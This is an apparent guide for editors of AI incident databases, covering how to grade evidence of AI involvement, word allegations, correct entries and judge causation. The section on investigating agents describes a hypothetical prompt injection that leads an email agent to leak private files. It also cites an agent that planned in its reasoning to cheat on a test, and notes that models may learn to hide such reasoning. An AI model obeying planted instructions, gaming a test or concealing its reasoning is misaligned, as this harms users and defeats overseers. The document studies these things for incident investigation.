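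An editor could easily have treated the original announcement as an official finding because it came from a prosecutor, but the police knew no more about how the video was made than any other viewer. The original file, the phone that recorded it or, if the video was fake, the genuine clip it was made from might have settled the question. Without such evidence, the video's origin remains unknown, and the fact that prosecutors backed away from the announcement doesn't prove that the video was real.

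### *State v. Smith*

The Nebraska Supreme Court decided *State v. Smith* on 4 December 2026. According to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026), the court found two citations to nonexistent cases in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer admitted that she had not checked them properly and could not explain how they got there, but she said that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" that section. The court removed the citations and the arguments that relied on them, and it referred her to its disciplinary counsel. It did not determine where the citations had come from.

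Axis Intelligence's LLM Production Incident Tracker nevertheless included the case among 48 incidents that it presented as documented. The entry reported the lawyer's denial accurately but listed generative AI as the AI system. Axis's published rules exclude judgments that identify false citations without establishing their origin, so the case did not qualify. Axis screens documents using a text-matching rule and an AI model that must quote the document exactly, and editors can also add records themselves. Newsroom America could not determine which of these methods had led to the case's inclusion. Requiring an exact quotation helps prevent invented sources, but a model can still misclassify a judgment that it quotes correctly.

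The denial doesn't rule out AI involvement. It comes from a lawyer facing discipline, who has a reason to deny using AI, and the quoted sentence covers only the writing. She could have written every word herself and still taken two citations from an AI research tool.

The absence of a finding isn't evidence against AI involvement either, because the court had no need to make one. In *Prososki v. Regan*, an earlier divorce appeal that the same court, the Nebraska Supreme Court, decided in March 2026, the brief was full of invented cases and quotations. The husband's lawyer denied using AI and blamed sloppy copying from Westlaw, a legal database, and a cracked laptop screen. The judges found that his claim to have filed the wrong draft "lacks credibility", but they wrote that their analysis was the same "regardless of whether AI was used". A lawyer has to verify a citation wherever it came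 from, so the origin made no difference to the outcome.

One tracker of court decisions, catalogued by Princeton University, covers cases in which generative AI produced the false content and leaves out the wider set of fake citations. This boundary is sensible, but it can be hard to apply because a court can decline to decide whether AI produced the content.

Some coverage of *Prososki* made a stronger claim about AI use than the judges did. The court described material as "potentially AI-generated", but Nebraska Public Media's headline, *Nebraska Supreme Court blasts AI-authored court filings, recommends discipline*, stated as fact that AI wrote the filings. Another tracker's entry, Legal AI Governance's *Prososki v. Regan*, at least records the lawyer's denial and his explanation.

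The circumstantial evidence of AI use was stronger in *Prososki* than in *State v. Smith*. News Channel Nebraska's *Nebraska attorney faces suspension over alleged AI use* (2026) reports 57 errors in 63 citations, which would be hard to produce by careless copying. Divorce.law, citing local outlets, reports that the lawyer first denied using AI but later admitted it. If that is accurate, his admission would be better evidence of AI use than anything in the opinion.

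### What an investigation of an agent needs

AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software, leave more traces than simple chatbots, but those traces are spread across more companies. Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an agent incident into three groups. System factors come from development, such as training data or standing instructions. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information the agent finds. Cognitive errors are failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly. They argue that investigators need activity logs, system documentation, access to the system and information about the agent's tools to test these explanations.

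Suppose an agent that manages someone's email sends private files to a stranger. The activity log might show that the user never asked for this and that the agent had just read a web page containing a hidden instruction. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. The log might also include the agent's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a task, which could show whether it mistook the hidden instruction for a request from the user.

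The documentation would show what standing instructions the developer had given the agent and whether the surrounding code was meant to filter out malicious text. With access to the system, investigators could run the same page through it again. Information about the email tool would show whether the agent had wider permissions than the job required.

Without the tool records, an investigator can blame the wrong component. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-support agent that looks up each caller's order history. When the order-history service limits the number of requests, the agent gives generic advice instead. From the conversation alone, this would look like poor reasoning by the model.

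Chains of thought also call for some caution. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent whose chain of thought showed that it planned to cheat on a test, but they also cite evidence that training models not to reason about cheating can lead them to hide it.

Records that can show whether an AI system was involved are seldom in one place. The user can usually save the visible conversation. The developer has the training records and often the full chain of thought, while the business that deployed the agent may hold the agent's instructions and the code around it. The email provider or bank keeps a separate log of what the agent did in the account. Ezell and colleagues want developers and deployers to retain the relevant information and give it to investigators on request, because public databases rarely receive it. A log that explains one incident may also contain months of someone's correspondence,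 and they acknowledge that their proposal has to be balanced against privacy.

### Disclosures that outsiders can't check

When nobody outside a company can see its logs, the company's own statement may be the only account of what happened. Such a statement can be good evidence of whether the company's product was involved, particularly if the company was reluctant to make it. For example, Hugging Face detected an intrusion into its own systems but needed OpenAI to trace it to an OpenAI test.

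Company statements about why a system misbehaved are weaker evidence. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. According to Ezell and colleagues, xAI attributed this to a change in Grok's standing instructions. Users could see the replies, but they had to take xAI's word for the change and the reason for it. Even a candid company may not know the cause. OpenAI wrote only that its training changes "may have played a part" in GPT-4o's flattery.

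A company's statement that it found no evidence of a malfunction does not rule out its AI system's involvement. The company may have searched only some of its logs, or none, and the system may have been in use and worked as designed. The statement is stronger evidence if it specifies which records the company searched and for which dates, and stronger still if an outsider could inspect those records.

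### The strike on a school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled military system, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

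According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike and said a human makes the final decision.

These accounts conflict less than they appear to. Maven could have proposed the school from a record that nobody had updated. The intelligence would then have been outdated, and Palantir could still maintain that its software had worked properly. An analyst could also have taken the same record from a database, with no AI involved. Palantir's denial concerns fault, so it fits either version.

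Maven's heavy use elsewhere in the campaign makes it more likely that the system handled this target too, but this is the same sort of inference as assuming that an unnamed chatbot is the market leader's. The military's file on the target would be far better evidence. It might show who or what proposed the site, how old the imagery was, what Maven displayed and whether Claude processed any of it. Even then, evidence that AI was involved would not by itself establish that reliance on it contributed to the deaths.

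### A proposed scale for AI involvement

Under the proposed scale below, an editor would separately grade the evidence for whether an AI system was used, which product it was, and what it did. The editor would also record any denial beside the grade.

- **0, unsupported:** there is only a guess or a marketing label.
- **1, circumstantial:** the evidence fits AI but also fits other explanations.
- **2, attributed:** someone apparently in a position to know says so, but outsiders can't check.
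- **3, established:** there is a reliable log or technical trace, a costly admission by someone who knew, or a finding by a body that examined the evidence.

| Case | Use | Product | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| *State v. Smith* | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Minab strike | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Pennsylvania video | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In *State v. Smith*, the invented citations are circumstantial evidence that someone used AI and that the AI made them up. No evidence identifies the product. The chance that AI produced the citations may well be above half, but Axis's rule requires an established origin, not just a probable one, so the grade is 3.

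An editor might reasonably have given the Pennsylvania video a 2 for use in March 2021, on the assumption that the police had analysed the file. The grade should have dropped to 1 once it emerged that an officer had only looked at the video. The girl's statement that the video was false was still evidence of fakery, but not of AI in particular.

For Minab, the officials cited in the press support a grade of 2 for the use of AI. The identification of Maven as the product gets a 1, because the evidence for it comes from the wider campaign. The system's action gets a 0, because "over-reliance on AI" doesn't identify anything the system produced. Publishing the target file could raise all three grades to 3, or lower them to 0 if it showed that analysts had chosen the site without any AI system.

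## Ranking sources, wording allegations and correcting the record

Most people who find an incident in a database read little more than its title. In about a dozen words, the editor has to say what happened and how much of it is established. The title also has to stay accurate as the incident goes from being reported in newspapers to being argued in court.

### The AIID's ranking of sources

Each AIID incident starts from a baseline report, the source from which an editor can best identify the event, the role of AI, the people harmed and the date. Atherton and McGregor rank the candidates in four tiers:

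1. a primary public document that directly establishes the event, such as a regulator's notice, a court filing, a recall report or a company disclosure
2. an independent news report with clear sourcing and a stable web address
3. a specialised or local source with facts that no other source has
4. a firsthand social-media post, if it is the only direct evidence

Among sources of similar quality, editors choose the earliest one without a paywall. They avoid untraceable screenshots and rewrites that add no reporting of their own.

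The top tier mixes documents of very different worth. An accident investigator's report and a plaintiff's complaint are both primary documents, but the investigator has examined evidence, while the plaintiff's lawyer has set out one side's case. Atherton and McGregor partly allow for this by warning that an institution's own document, though reliable on what the institution said and did, may be "self-protective about responsibility". Ranking the sources separately for each claim would be safer. For example, a reporter who watched a robotaxi block a street is a better source on the obstruction than a legal brief written six months later.

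The number of reports attached to an entry adds little to the evidence, since forty articles that all rest on the same complaint amount to one source. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found between 1 and 58 reports per incident in the AIID. One prolific submitter told the researchers that the search for more articles ended when new ones added nothing interesting or when time ran out.

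### What each court document proves

A US civil lawsuit opens with a complaint, which contains the plaintiff's version of the facts and the legal claims based on them. In federal court, the lawyer who signs it certifies that the factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will after further investigation. That is a low standard, and many paragraphs begin "on information and belief", which usually means that the plaintiff suspects something but can't yet show it. The defendant generally can't sue for defamation over a complaint. So a complaint proves only that someone made an accusation on a certain date. Its attachments may prove more. A complete chat log, for example, is evidence if it is genuine.

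A defendant often files a motion to dismiss before responding to the facts. The judge then assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid legal claim. If the judge denies the motion, newspapers may report that a court has "ruled against" the company, although the court has not tested any evidence. A dismissal can also leave the facts untested, because the judge may have concluded only that the law offers no remedy even if every allegation is true.

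In its answer, the company responds to each allegation in the complaint by admitting it, denying it, or pleading that it doesn't know enough to respond, which counts as a denial. Admissions are most useful to an editor because they normally bind the company for the rest of the case. Denials are routine and prove only that the company disputes the point. A company can also plead defences that contradict each other, so one that argues the user ignored its warning has not conceded that the chatbot gave dangerous advice.

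A jury reaches its verdict after hearing the evidence, and in most civil cases it decides whether a claim is more likely true than not. What an editor can conclude from the verdict depends on what the judge asked the jury. A general verdict may give only the winner and the sum awarded. If the jurors answered written questions, they may have stated separately that the product was defective and that it contributed to the injury. A verdict for the company means that the plaintiff failed to prove something essential, though not necessarily causation. Judges and appeal courts can also overturn verdicts.

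Default judgments are much weaker evidence than findings, although the two look alike. If a defendant never appears, the court generally treats the factual allegations about liability as admitted, so the judgment may rest on facts that nobody contested.

A settlement is a contract that ends the dispute, usually without an admission. A company may settle a case it expects to win. Suppose its lawyers put the chance of losing at 10 percent, the likely award at $20 million and the cost of a trial at $3 million. The expected cost of going to trial is 0.1 × $20 million + $3 million, or $5 million, so settling for $4 million saves money on average. A payment of $15 million would be harder to explain that way, though the company might also be paying to keep its internal documents out of court. Regulators also often settle without an admission, so an editor should check whether an agency made a finding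 or only announced an agreement.

### Wording by evidential status

The AIID's wording rules follow most of these distinctions. Atherton and McGregor give editors a default for each kind of evidence:

- **Pending lawsuit or other accusation:** use "allegedly", "reportedly" or "purportedly".
- **Admission:** state the admitted event as fact, and keep the caution for any cause or harm still in dispute.
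- **Formal finding by a court or regulator:** state the finding directly, and name the body if that helps.
- **Settlement without admission:** continue to describe the wrongdoing as alleged.
- **Disputed authenticity:** attribute the judgment, as in "Video Reportedly Identified as AI-Generated".

A hedge applies only to the words it modifies, and the guide's template for technical failures puts it in the wrong place: "[System or deployer] Reportedly [failed action], [causing harm]". An editor using it might write "Chatbot Reportedly Gave Wrong Dose, Causing Overdose", which hedges the advice but states the causation as fact. The causation is usually less certain, because a saved chat can prove what the chatbot advised while the cause of the overdose is still unknown. "Chatbot Gave Wrong Dose, Allegedly Contributing to Overdose" would be more accurate.

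The causal verb matters as much as the adverb. "Caused" is the strongest and suggests that nothing else mattered much. "Contributed to" allows for other causes and fits the AIID's meaning of "implicated". "After" and "later" state only a sequence, although many readers will infer a cause from them.

### An invented case, from news story to settlement

Suppose a supermarket chain called Fennick offers a recipe chatbot. In March, a local newspaper interviews a woman whose father has kidney disease. She says that the chatbot recommended a salt substitute made of potassium chloride and that his heart stopped two days later. Potassium chloride is dangerous for people whose kidneys can't clear potassium. The newspaper has seen a screenshot of the chat.

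The father sues in June. His lawyers attach the full chat and a hospital record that confirms his kidney disease, a very high potassium level and the cardiac arrest. The record does not include what he had eaten. In September the judge refuses to dismiss the case. In its October answer, Fennick admits that the chatbot recommended the product but denies that the recommendation caused the cardiac arrest. The two sides settle the following spring for an undisclosed sum, without an admission of liability.

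| Stage | Title | Causal wording in the description |
|---|---|---|
| News story | Fennick Recipe Chatbot Reportedly Recommended Potassium Salt to Kidney Patient Before Cardiac Arrest | His daughter blames the chatbot's advice. |
| Complaint | Fennick Recipe Chatbot Allegedly Contributed to Kidney Patient's Cardiac Arrest by Recommending Potassium Salt | In a lawsuit, he alleges that the advice led to the cardiac arrest. |
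| Answer | Fennick Recipe Chatbot Recommended Potassium Salt to Kidney Patient, Allegedly Contributing to Cardiac Arrest | Fennick admits the recommendation but denies that it caused the cardiac arrest. |
| Settlement | No change | The parties settled without an admission of liability. |

The complaint justifies a stronger verb because the father now formally alleges causation, but the whole title is still an accusation. An editor who wanted a stable title could reasonably keep the March wording and put the lawsuit in the description. Fennick's answer matters more, because the recommendation no longer needs a hedge and "allegedly" moves to the causal claim.

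The editor adds the judge's September ruling to the record as another report and keeps the title as it is. The settlement doesn't change the title either, even if a newspaper runs the headline "Fennick pays family over chatbot poisoning". Nor does the settlement cancel the admission, so the editor has no reason to put "reportedly" back. If the case had gone to trial and the jury had answered a written question in the father's favour, the title could have been "Jury Found Fennick Chatbot's Advice Contributed to Kidney Patient's Cardiac Arrest".

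### Letting the accused reply

Fennick had no formal part in any of these titles. The AIID began tagging responses from developers and deployers in 2023, but Richards and colleagues found responses on only 5.8 percent of the incidents added since then. They also judged that 97 percent of the tagged reports did not fit the database's definition, which requires an official public response from an organisation allegedly responsible. Many recorded the reactions of victims or legislators, and others quoted a company spokesperson answering a journalist. Companies may be reluctant to respond, but the editors' guide also has no step for notifying them and inviting a reply.

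SaferProducts.gov, the US consumer-product database, has such a step. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Publicly Available Consumer Product Safety Information Database* (2021), the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) sends each eligible report to the manufacturer, within five business days if it can, and publishes it within ten business days of sending it. The manufacturer can have a comment published alongside the report, but must vouch for the comment's truth, as the submitter must for the report's.

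Anyone can also claim that a report or comment is "materially inaccurate", which means false or misleading in a way that would affect a reasonable consumer's decision about the product. The objector must identify the exact passage and supply evidence. If the CPSC agrees after publication, it has seven business days to correct the entry, add information or remove the false material, and it must favour correction over deleting the whole report. The manufacturer isn't entitled to keep a report offline while the CPSC is still deciding a claim.

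The same rules protect the person who reports. The CPSC never publishes the submitter's name and gives it to the manufacturer only with written consent. The manufacturer may then use it only to verify the report. The AIID's sources are usually public already, so its editors have less to withhold, but Atherton and McGregor tell them to leave out names that add nothing, such as that of an elderly scam victim.

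The process can go badly when the CPSC and a company can't agree on how to correct a report, as happened with a local government agency's report of an infant's death. According to the Fourth Circuit's *Company Doe v. Public Citizen* (2014), the CPSC redacted parts of the report and proposed several corrected versions, but the company maintained that none was fit to publish. The trial judge barred publication because he found that the report was materially inaccurate and did not describe a harm "relating to the use" of the product.

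The judge may well have been right, but outsiders could not tell because the case was sealed. The opinion he released carried redactions that the company had proposed. The Consumer Federation of America (2012) complained that even the identity of the expert witness remained secret. The federation and two other consumer groups appealed the secrecy, and in April 2014 the appeal court ordered the entire case unsealed. The ban on publishing the report stood because the CPSC had dropped its own appeal. Michelman recounts in *Company Doe Unmasked* that the company later identified itself as Ergobaby, a maker of baby carriers.

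A ten-day notice period would protect AI companies less than it protects manufacturers, because an AIID entry usually repeats a story that is already in the news. Letting companies publish a reply would be more useful. If Fennick could attach a short comment to its entry, readers would see the denial without having to find the court file.

### The "disputed" label

Database editors also need a way to record disagreements they can't resolve. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, a catalogue of more than 300,000 software flaws and one of the models for the AIID, uses a "disputed" tag. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), if an organisation makes a good-faith effort but can't decide whether something is a real vulnerability, it should give it a number anyway so that people can discuss it. Anyone who disagrees can dispute the record.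 If the organisation then applies the tag, it must explain why in the record, and members of the programme must show both the tag and the explanation whenever they display the record.

Disputed CVE records are rare. In runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), Tod Beardsley, a member of the CVE programme's board, counted about 40,500 records labelled 2025. Of these, 120 were still disputed in early January, and the programme had rejected another 18 after a dispute. Beardsley concluded that disputes seldom lead to rejection, but his 2024 figures support this less clearly, with 82 records rejected after a dispute and 105 still disputed.

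A critic of the tag on oss-sec, a mailing list about open-source security, complained that disputes often stay open forever and that most users cannot tell disputed records apart. The CVE Board has discussed whether a panel should settle such disputes or whether users are better served by seeing both views. For AI incidents, showing both views is more realistic, because a panel without access to the company's logs would have little evidence to base a decision on.

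### Whether "alleged" survives counting

The most serious objection to careful wording is that it is lost when someone counts the entries. A researcher who tallies incidents by company gives each one the same weight, whether the title contains "allegedly" or reports a court's finding. Even people who know the database well drop the word. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) quotes the official definition with "alleged" in it, but its abstract describes AI incidents as "harm events to individuals and society". Richards and colleagues write that members of the public "were harmed the most, in 39% of incidents". They caution that media reports are not objective accounts, but anyone who quotes the 39% figure can easily omit that caution. Two papers are too few to show how often this happens.

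The usual reply is that a database that waited for findings would be nearly empty. Richards and colleagues support this, noting that most AIID incidents have no official investigation report. The remaining entries would also be unrepresentative. In 9.4 percent of the incidents they studied, neither the developer nor the deployer was known, and 80 percent of those involved deepfakes. Courts will probably never make findings about most of these incidents, because there is no known party to sue. Requiring findings would also let companies avoid entries by settling. Fennick's case would have produced no entry, even though Fennick had admitted what its chatbot recommended.

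That is a good argument for recording allegations, but it doesn't justify keeping the uncertainty only in the prose. Paeth and colleagues, who include several of the database's editors, acknowledge this weakness. They distinguish facts unavailable to editors, such as a model's configuration, from facts that nobody can obtain. A log may be lost or corrupted, and nobody can observe whether the harm would have happened without the AI system. Even mandatory reporting would leave such gaps. They argue that uncertainty should not stop incident reporting, any more than it did in aviation, but they concede that the AIID's core editing method "does not explicitly address such uncertainty".

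They leave that work to classification schemes built on the database. In one of these, the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, annotators label each technical cause as "known" or "potential". They also save their reasoning and the relevant passage from the reports, so that a later reviewer can upgrade or downgrade the label. At the time of the paper, annotators had applied the taxonomy to 188 of the more than 750 incidents.

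The AIID could add a similar field to every entry, recording whether each main claim is alleged, admitted, found or disputed. Suppose two chatbot makers have 40 entries each. The first has admitted contributing to the harm, or a court has found that it did, in 25 of its entries, but the same is true of only 2 of the second's. Counting entries by status would show this difference, which a count of titles would hide. Some users would ignore the field, as they ignore the CVE tag, but the data would keep the distinction even after the titles were gone.

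### Correcting, downgrading and removing entries

Editors should change an incident's title when new evidence changes the standing of a claim in it, whether by strengthening or weakening the claim. Leaving "allegedly" in place after a court has made a finding is an error, and it is unfair to the person who was harmed. Most other developments belong in the attached reports. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to rewrite the description only if the event, the harm or the AI mechanism now looks different, so that the description doesn't become a running news digest.

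Stronger evidence may call for reclassification. Suppose a journalist obtains receipts showing that Fennick's customer had been buying the same potassium salt every month for a year before he consulted the chatbot. His cardiac arrest would probably have happened anyway, so the case fails the but-for test. The chatbot still gave dangerous advice to a kidney patient, so the record could be kept as an issue. If instead the advice had come from a fixed web page written by a dietitian, no AI system would be involved, and the editors should remove the entry.

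Atherton and McGregor give a similar rule for discredited sources, such as a forged forensic report. Editors should pause or revise the entry, and if they can no longer support the claim that AI was involved, they may have to reclassify or remove it, even without proof that AI was absent. By that standard, editors should have reclassified or removed any entry calling the Pennsylvania cheerleading video a deepfake once prosecutors conceded that they couldn't prove it was fake.

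A company's denial is not enough by itself to remove an entry. Neither is a plaintiff dropping a case, since the plaintiff may have run out of money. SaferProducts.gov puts the burden of proof on whoever objects. That is reasonable for a company that holds the logs, but much less so for a private individual accused of making a deepfake. Editors should require less proof from that person, who may have no way to show they didn't make it.

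Editors should keep a visible record of every change. Suppose a researcher finds twelve incidents for Fennick in June and nine in December. Without a change history, the researcher can't tell whether the editors merged duplicates, corrected mistakes or removed incidents under legal pressure. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to correct errors transparently, but treat notes about later developments as optional. The CVE list has a similar weakness. Its rules require an explanation for every rejected record, yet Beardsley had to write a script to search old versions of the files and find out which records had changed.

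A visible history also helps the accused, because copies of the old title survive in spreadsheets and news stories that the database doesn't control. Fennick could show a journalist a dated correction, whereas a missing page would prove nothing. But a public history can also keep a false accusation in circulation. Editors can limit this by leaving the incident number, the date and the reason for removal on the public page, and moving the original text to a closed archive. The CPSC already does something similar. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, if a correction leaves a report without the minimum information for publication, the agency takes no further public action on it but keeps the corrected version for its own use.

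## Judging whether the AI system contributed to the harm

Even complete chat logs and medical records can't show what would have happened to someone without the chatbot's advice. Lawyers, drug-safety assessors and epidemiologists have all developed ways to estimate this, and AI incident databases have mostly borrowed the lawyers' methods.

### The but-for test

Under the but-for test, as Atherton and McGregor word it, the AIID's editors ask whether the harm would probably have occurred "in substantially the same way" without the system's action, output, omission or delegated authority. The test works well when a harm has one obvious cause, such as a robotaxi blocking an ambulance on a street that would otherwise be clear.

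The but-for test fails when two causes are each enough on their own. Suppose a housing office stops a subsidy whenever its fraud model flags a tenant, and also whenever a tenant misses a form. One tenant's flag and missed form reach the clerk on the same morning. Removing either one would not have saved her subsidy, because the other was enough to end it. Under the but-for test, neither counts as a cause, so the loss is left unexplained.

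A failure to warn is hard to judge because the editor has to imagine the warning and guess whether anyone would have acted on it. Suppose Fennick's recipe chatbot had said nothing about kidney disease, but the packet of potassium salt carried a clear warning and the customer bought it anyway. A warning from the chatbot would probably have changed nothing. The editor also needs a reason to single out the chatbot's silence, since the customer's pharmacist didn't warn him either. The usual reason is a duty or a promise to warn. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

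When a scammer uses an AI system, whether it probably made the difference for a given victim depends on how much it raised the scam's success rate. Suppose a man phones grandparents, pretends to be a grandson in jail and asks for bail money. He fools 2 in 100 using his own voice and 6 in 100 using an AI clone of the grandson's voice, including the 2 he would have fooled anyway. The clone made the difference for 4 of the 6 victims, so any one of them probably would not have been fooled but for the clone. If he fooled only 3 in 100 with the clone, it would have made the difference for 1 of the 3, and any one of them probably would have been fooled without it, even though the caller used the same tool and script.

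Editors almost never know these rates. It is better to define the harm as the money lost and admit that the answer is uncertain than to avoid the question by saying that a scam with a cloned voice is not "substantially the same" as one without it. By that reasoning, nearly every event in which someone used AI would pass the test.

An AI system can contribute to a harm even when a person approved the decision. If a clerk reads the model's flag, checks the tenant's file and signs the order, the editor should ask what the clerk would have done without the flag. She might have reached the same decision from the file alone. But if clerks open only the files that the model flags, she would never have looked at this one, and the flag contributed even if her reasoning was sound. Ezell and colleagues point to a scheme from aviation that classifies causes at four levels, from an organisation's practices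 down to the unsafe act itself, which in this case is signing the order.

### A necessary part of a sufficient set

The NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set", handles cases in which two causes were each enough to produce the harm. Under this test, a condition counts as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that were together enough to produce the harm. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré developed the idea, and the legal scholar Richard Wright later named it.

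In the tenant's case, the flag, the office's rule about flags and a clerk who applied the rule were together enough to stop the subsidy. Without the flag, the other two would not have been enough, so the flag was a cause. By the same reasoning, the missed form was also a cause.

The test also rules out a possible cause that arrives too late. If the clerk stopped the subsidy on Monday because of the form and the flag arrived on Wednesday, the flag was not a cause. Any set that includes the flag must also include a subsidy that was still running when the clerk read the flag, and by Wednesday the subsidy had already stopped.

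NESS helps less with the other hard cases. An editor still has to guess whether the customer would have heeded a warning or the grandmother would have believed an unfamiliar voice. The test also counts trivial conditions as causes, such as the office's electricity supply, which is a necessary part of the same set as the flag. The AIID's requirement that the system played an important role excludes these, though "important" is a matter of judgment. A sensible procedure is to start with the but-for question and turn to NESS only when the sources show a second cause that would have been enough by itself.

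### General and specific causation

Courts that hear cases about drugs and chemicals usually distinguish general causation, which is whether a product can cause a kind of harm at all, from specific causation, which is whether it did so in a particular case. They judge general causation using evidence from groups of people, and specific causation mainly from one person's records.

Two kinds of lawsuit against OpenAI show the difference. In one, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medicine that controlled her seizures, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Neurologists already know that stopping such medicine can lead to fatal seizures. The remaining questions are mostly specific to her case, such as whether she followed the schedule and whether she would have stopped the medicine anyway.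 A count of the pills left in the bottle that matched the schedule in the chat would be strong evidence that she had followed it.

In suits over suicides, general causation is also in question. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, suggest a plausible mechanism in which a user's existing vulnerabilities interact with a chatbot's tendency to flatter and invent things, contributing to delusional thinking. A plausible mechanism shows that an effect could exist, but not that it does or how large it is.

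Most of the data so far come from people who reported harm. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports from people who said chatbot use had harmed their own mental health or that of someone close to them. Many described delusional beliefs that the chatbot seemed to confirm, and four second-hand reports described a suicide. Because the participants chose to take part, the study can show what such harm looks like but not how often it occurs or whether it is more common among chatbot users than other people.

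According to *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), clinical trials report reduced symptoms in people with mild to moderate problems, but they tend to use specialised AI and exclude people at high risk. These trials therefore provide little evidence about how a general-purpose chatbot affects a suicidal teenager.

Health records avoid some of the self-selection. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues searched the records of about 54,000 psychiatric patients and found a few dozen whose notes described possibly harmful chatbot use. But clinicians don't routinely ask about chatbots, and the search did not compare users with similar patients who never used one, so it can't show whether chatbots made anyone worse. The psychiatric case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* says that longitudinal population studies,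 which follow large groups over time, are still needed.

Software, unlike most drugs, often changes from one version to the next. The coordinated California lawsuits arise from GPT-4o, according to the Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*. A study that found no added risk from a later model might not settle whether GPT-4o was dangerous in 2025.

Judges often face disputes about general causation before trial, when they decide which experts the jury may hear. Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm* (2025) reports that a Los Angeles judge allowed all but one of 11 proposed experts to testify in litigation over social media's effects on young users. The ruling let jurors weigh the experts' evidence but did not mean that the judge thought it was right.

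### Two drug-safety scales

Drug-safety assessors judge specific causation every day, usually with little information about the case. They use causality assessment, a structured judgment of how likely it is that a drug caused the harm in one case. *Adverse drug reaction and causality assessment scales* (Zaki, 2011) describes the two most widely used methods.

The World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which runs its international drug-monitoring programme, publish a scale known as WHO-UMC. An assessor reads the whole case and chooses the category that fits best:

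| Category | Timing | Other explanations | After stopping the drug | After restarting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible | Disease or other drugs cannot explain the event | Plausible response | Satisfactory result, if necessary |
| Probable | Reasonable | Unlikely | Clinically reasonable response | Not required |
| Possible | Reasonable | Could also explain the event | Information may be missing or unclear | Not required |
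| Unlikely | Makes a link improbable | Plausible | Not required | Not required |

"Certain" also requires a recognised medical or pharmacological event. Two further categories cover cases that the assessor can't grade. "Conditional" means that more data are needed or on the way, and "unassessable" means that the information is insufficient or contradictory and nobody can add to it. AI incident databases could use "unassessable". It would describe the public evidence on what Maven contributed to the strike on the school in Minab better than "possible" would.

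The Naranjo scale, published in 1981, replaces overall judgment with ten questions. "Don't know" always scores zero.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 |
| 2. Did the event come after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 |
| 3. Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug or took an antidote? | +1 | 0 |
| 4. Did it return when the patient restarted the drug? | +2 | −1 |
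| 5. Could other causes alone have produced it? | −1 | +2 |
| 6. Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 |
| 7. Did tests find a toxic level of the drug in the body? | +1 | 0 |
| 8. Did the reaction get worse with a higher dose or milder with a lower one? | +1 | 0 |
| 9. Had the patient reacted similarly to the same or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 |
| 10. Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 |

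A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful".

Suppose a patient starts an antibiotic and develops a rash two days later. Doctors know that the drug can cause rashes (+1), the timing fits (+2), the rash clears when she stops taking it (+1), and her doctor finds no other likely cause (+2) and has examined the rash (+1). The total is 7, or "probable". If she restarted the drug and the rash came back, the total would rise to 9, or "definite". If she had also started a second medicine that week that could have caused the rash, question 5, about other causes, would score −1 instead of +2, and the original total would fall to 4, or "possible".

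Stopping and restarting the drug count so heavily because together they test the same patient with and without it. Doctors rarely restart a drug deliberately after a serious reaction, so many real cases are never rated "definite".

### How well assessors agree

A scale is of little use if different people get different answers from it. In *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*, Gallagher, Kirkham and colleagues (2011) objected that Naranjo's point values had no published justification and that it is hard to answer "no" to question 5. They built the Liverpool tool, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, and revised it until the seven investigators were satisfied.

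The same seven investigators then tested the Liverpool tool, measuring agreement with kappa, which runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. The tool's kappa was 0.48 on the 40 cases that had helped shape it and 0.60 on 40 new ones, compared with 0.45 and 0.44 for Naranjo. On 37 published case reports, the Liverpool tool's kappa was 0.43.

*Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017) tested the Liverpool tool independently in South Africa. Four experienced raters judged 48 cases. On each case, two raters used the Liverpool tool and the other two used WHO-UMC. Kappa was 0.27 for the Liverpool tool, far below what its developers had found, and 0.61 for WHO-UMC. Pairs of raters chose the same category in 22 of the 48 cases with the Liverpool tool and in 34 with WHO-UMC.

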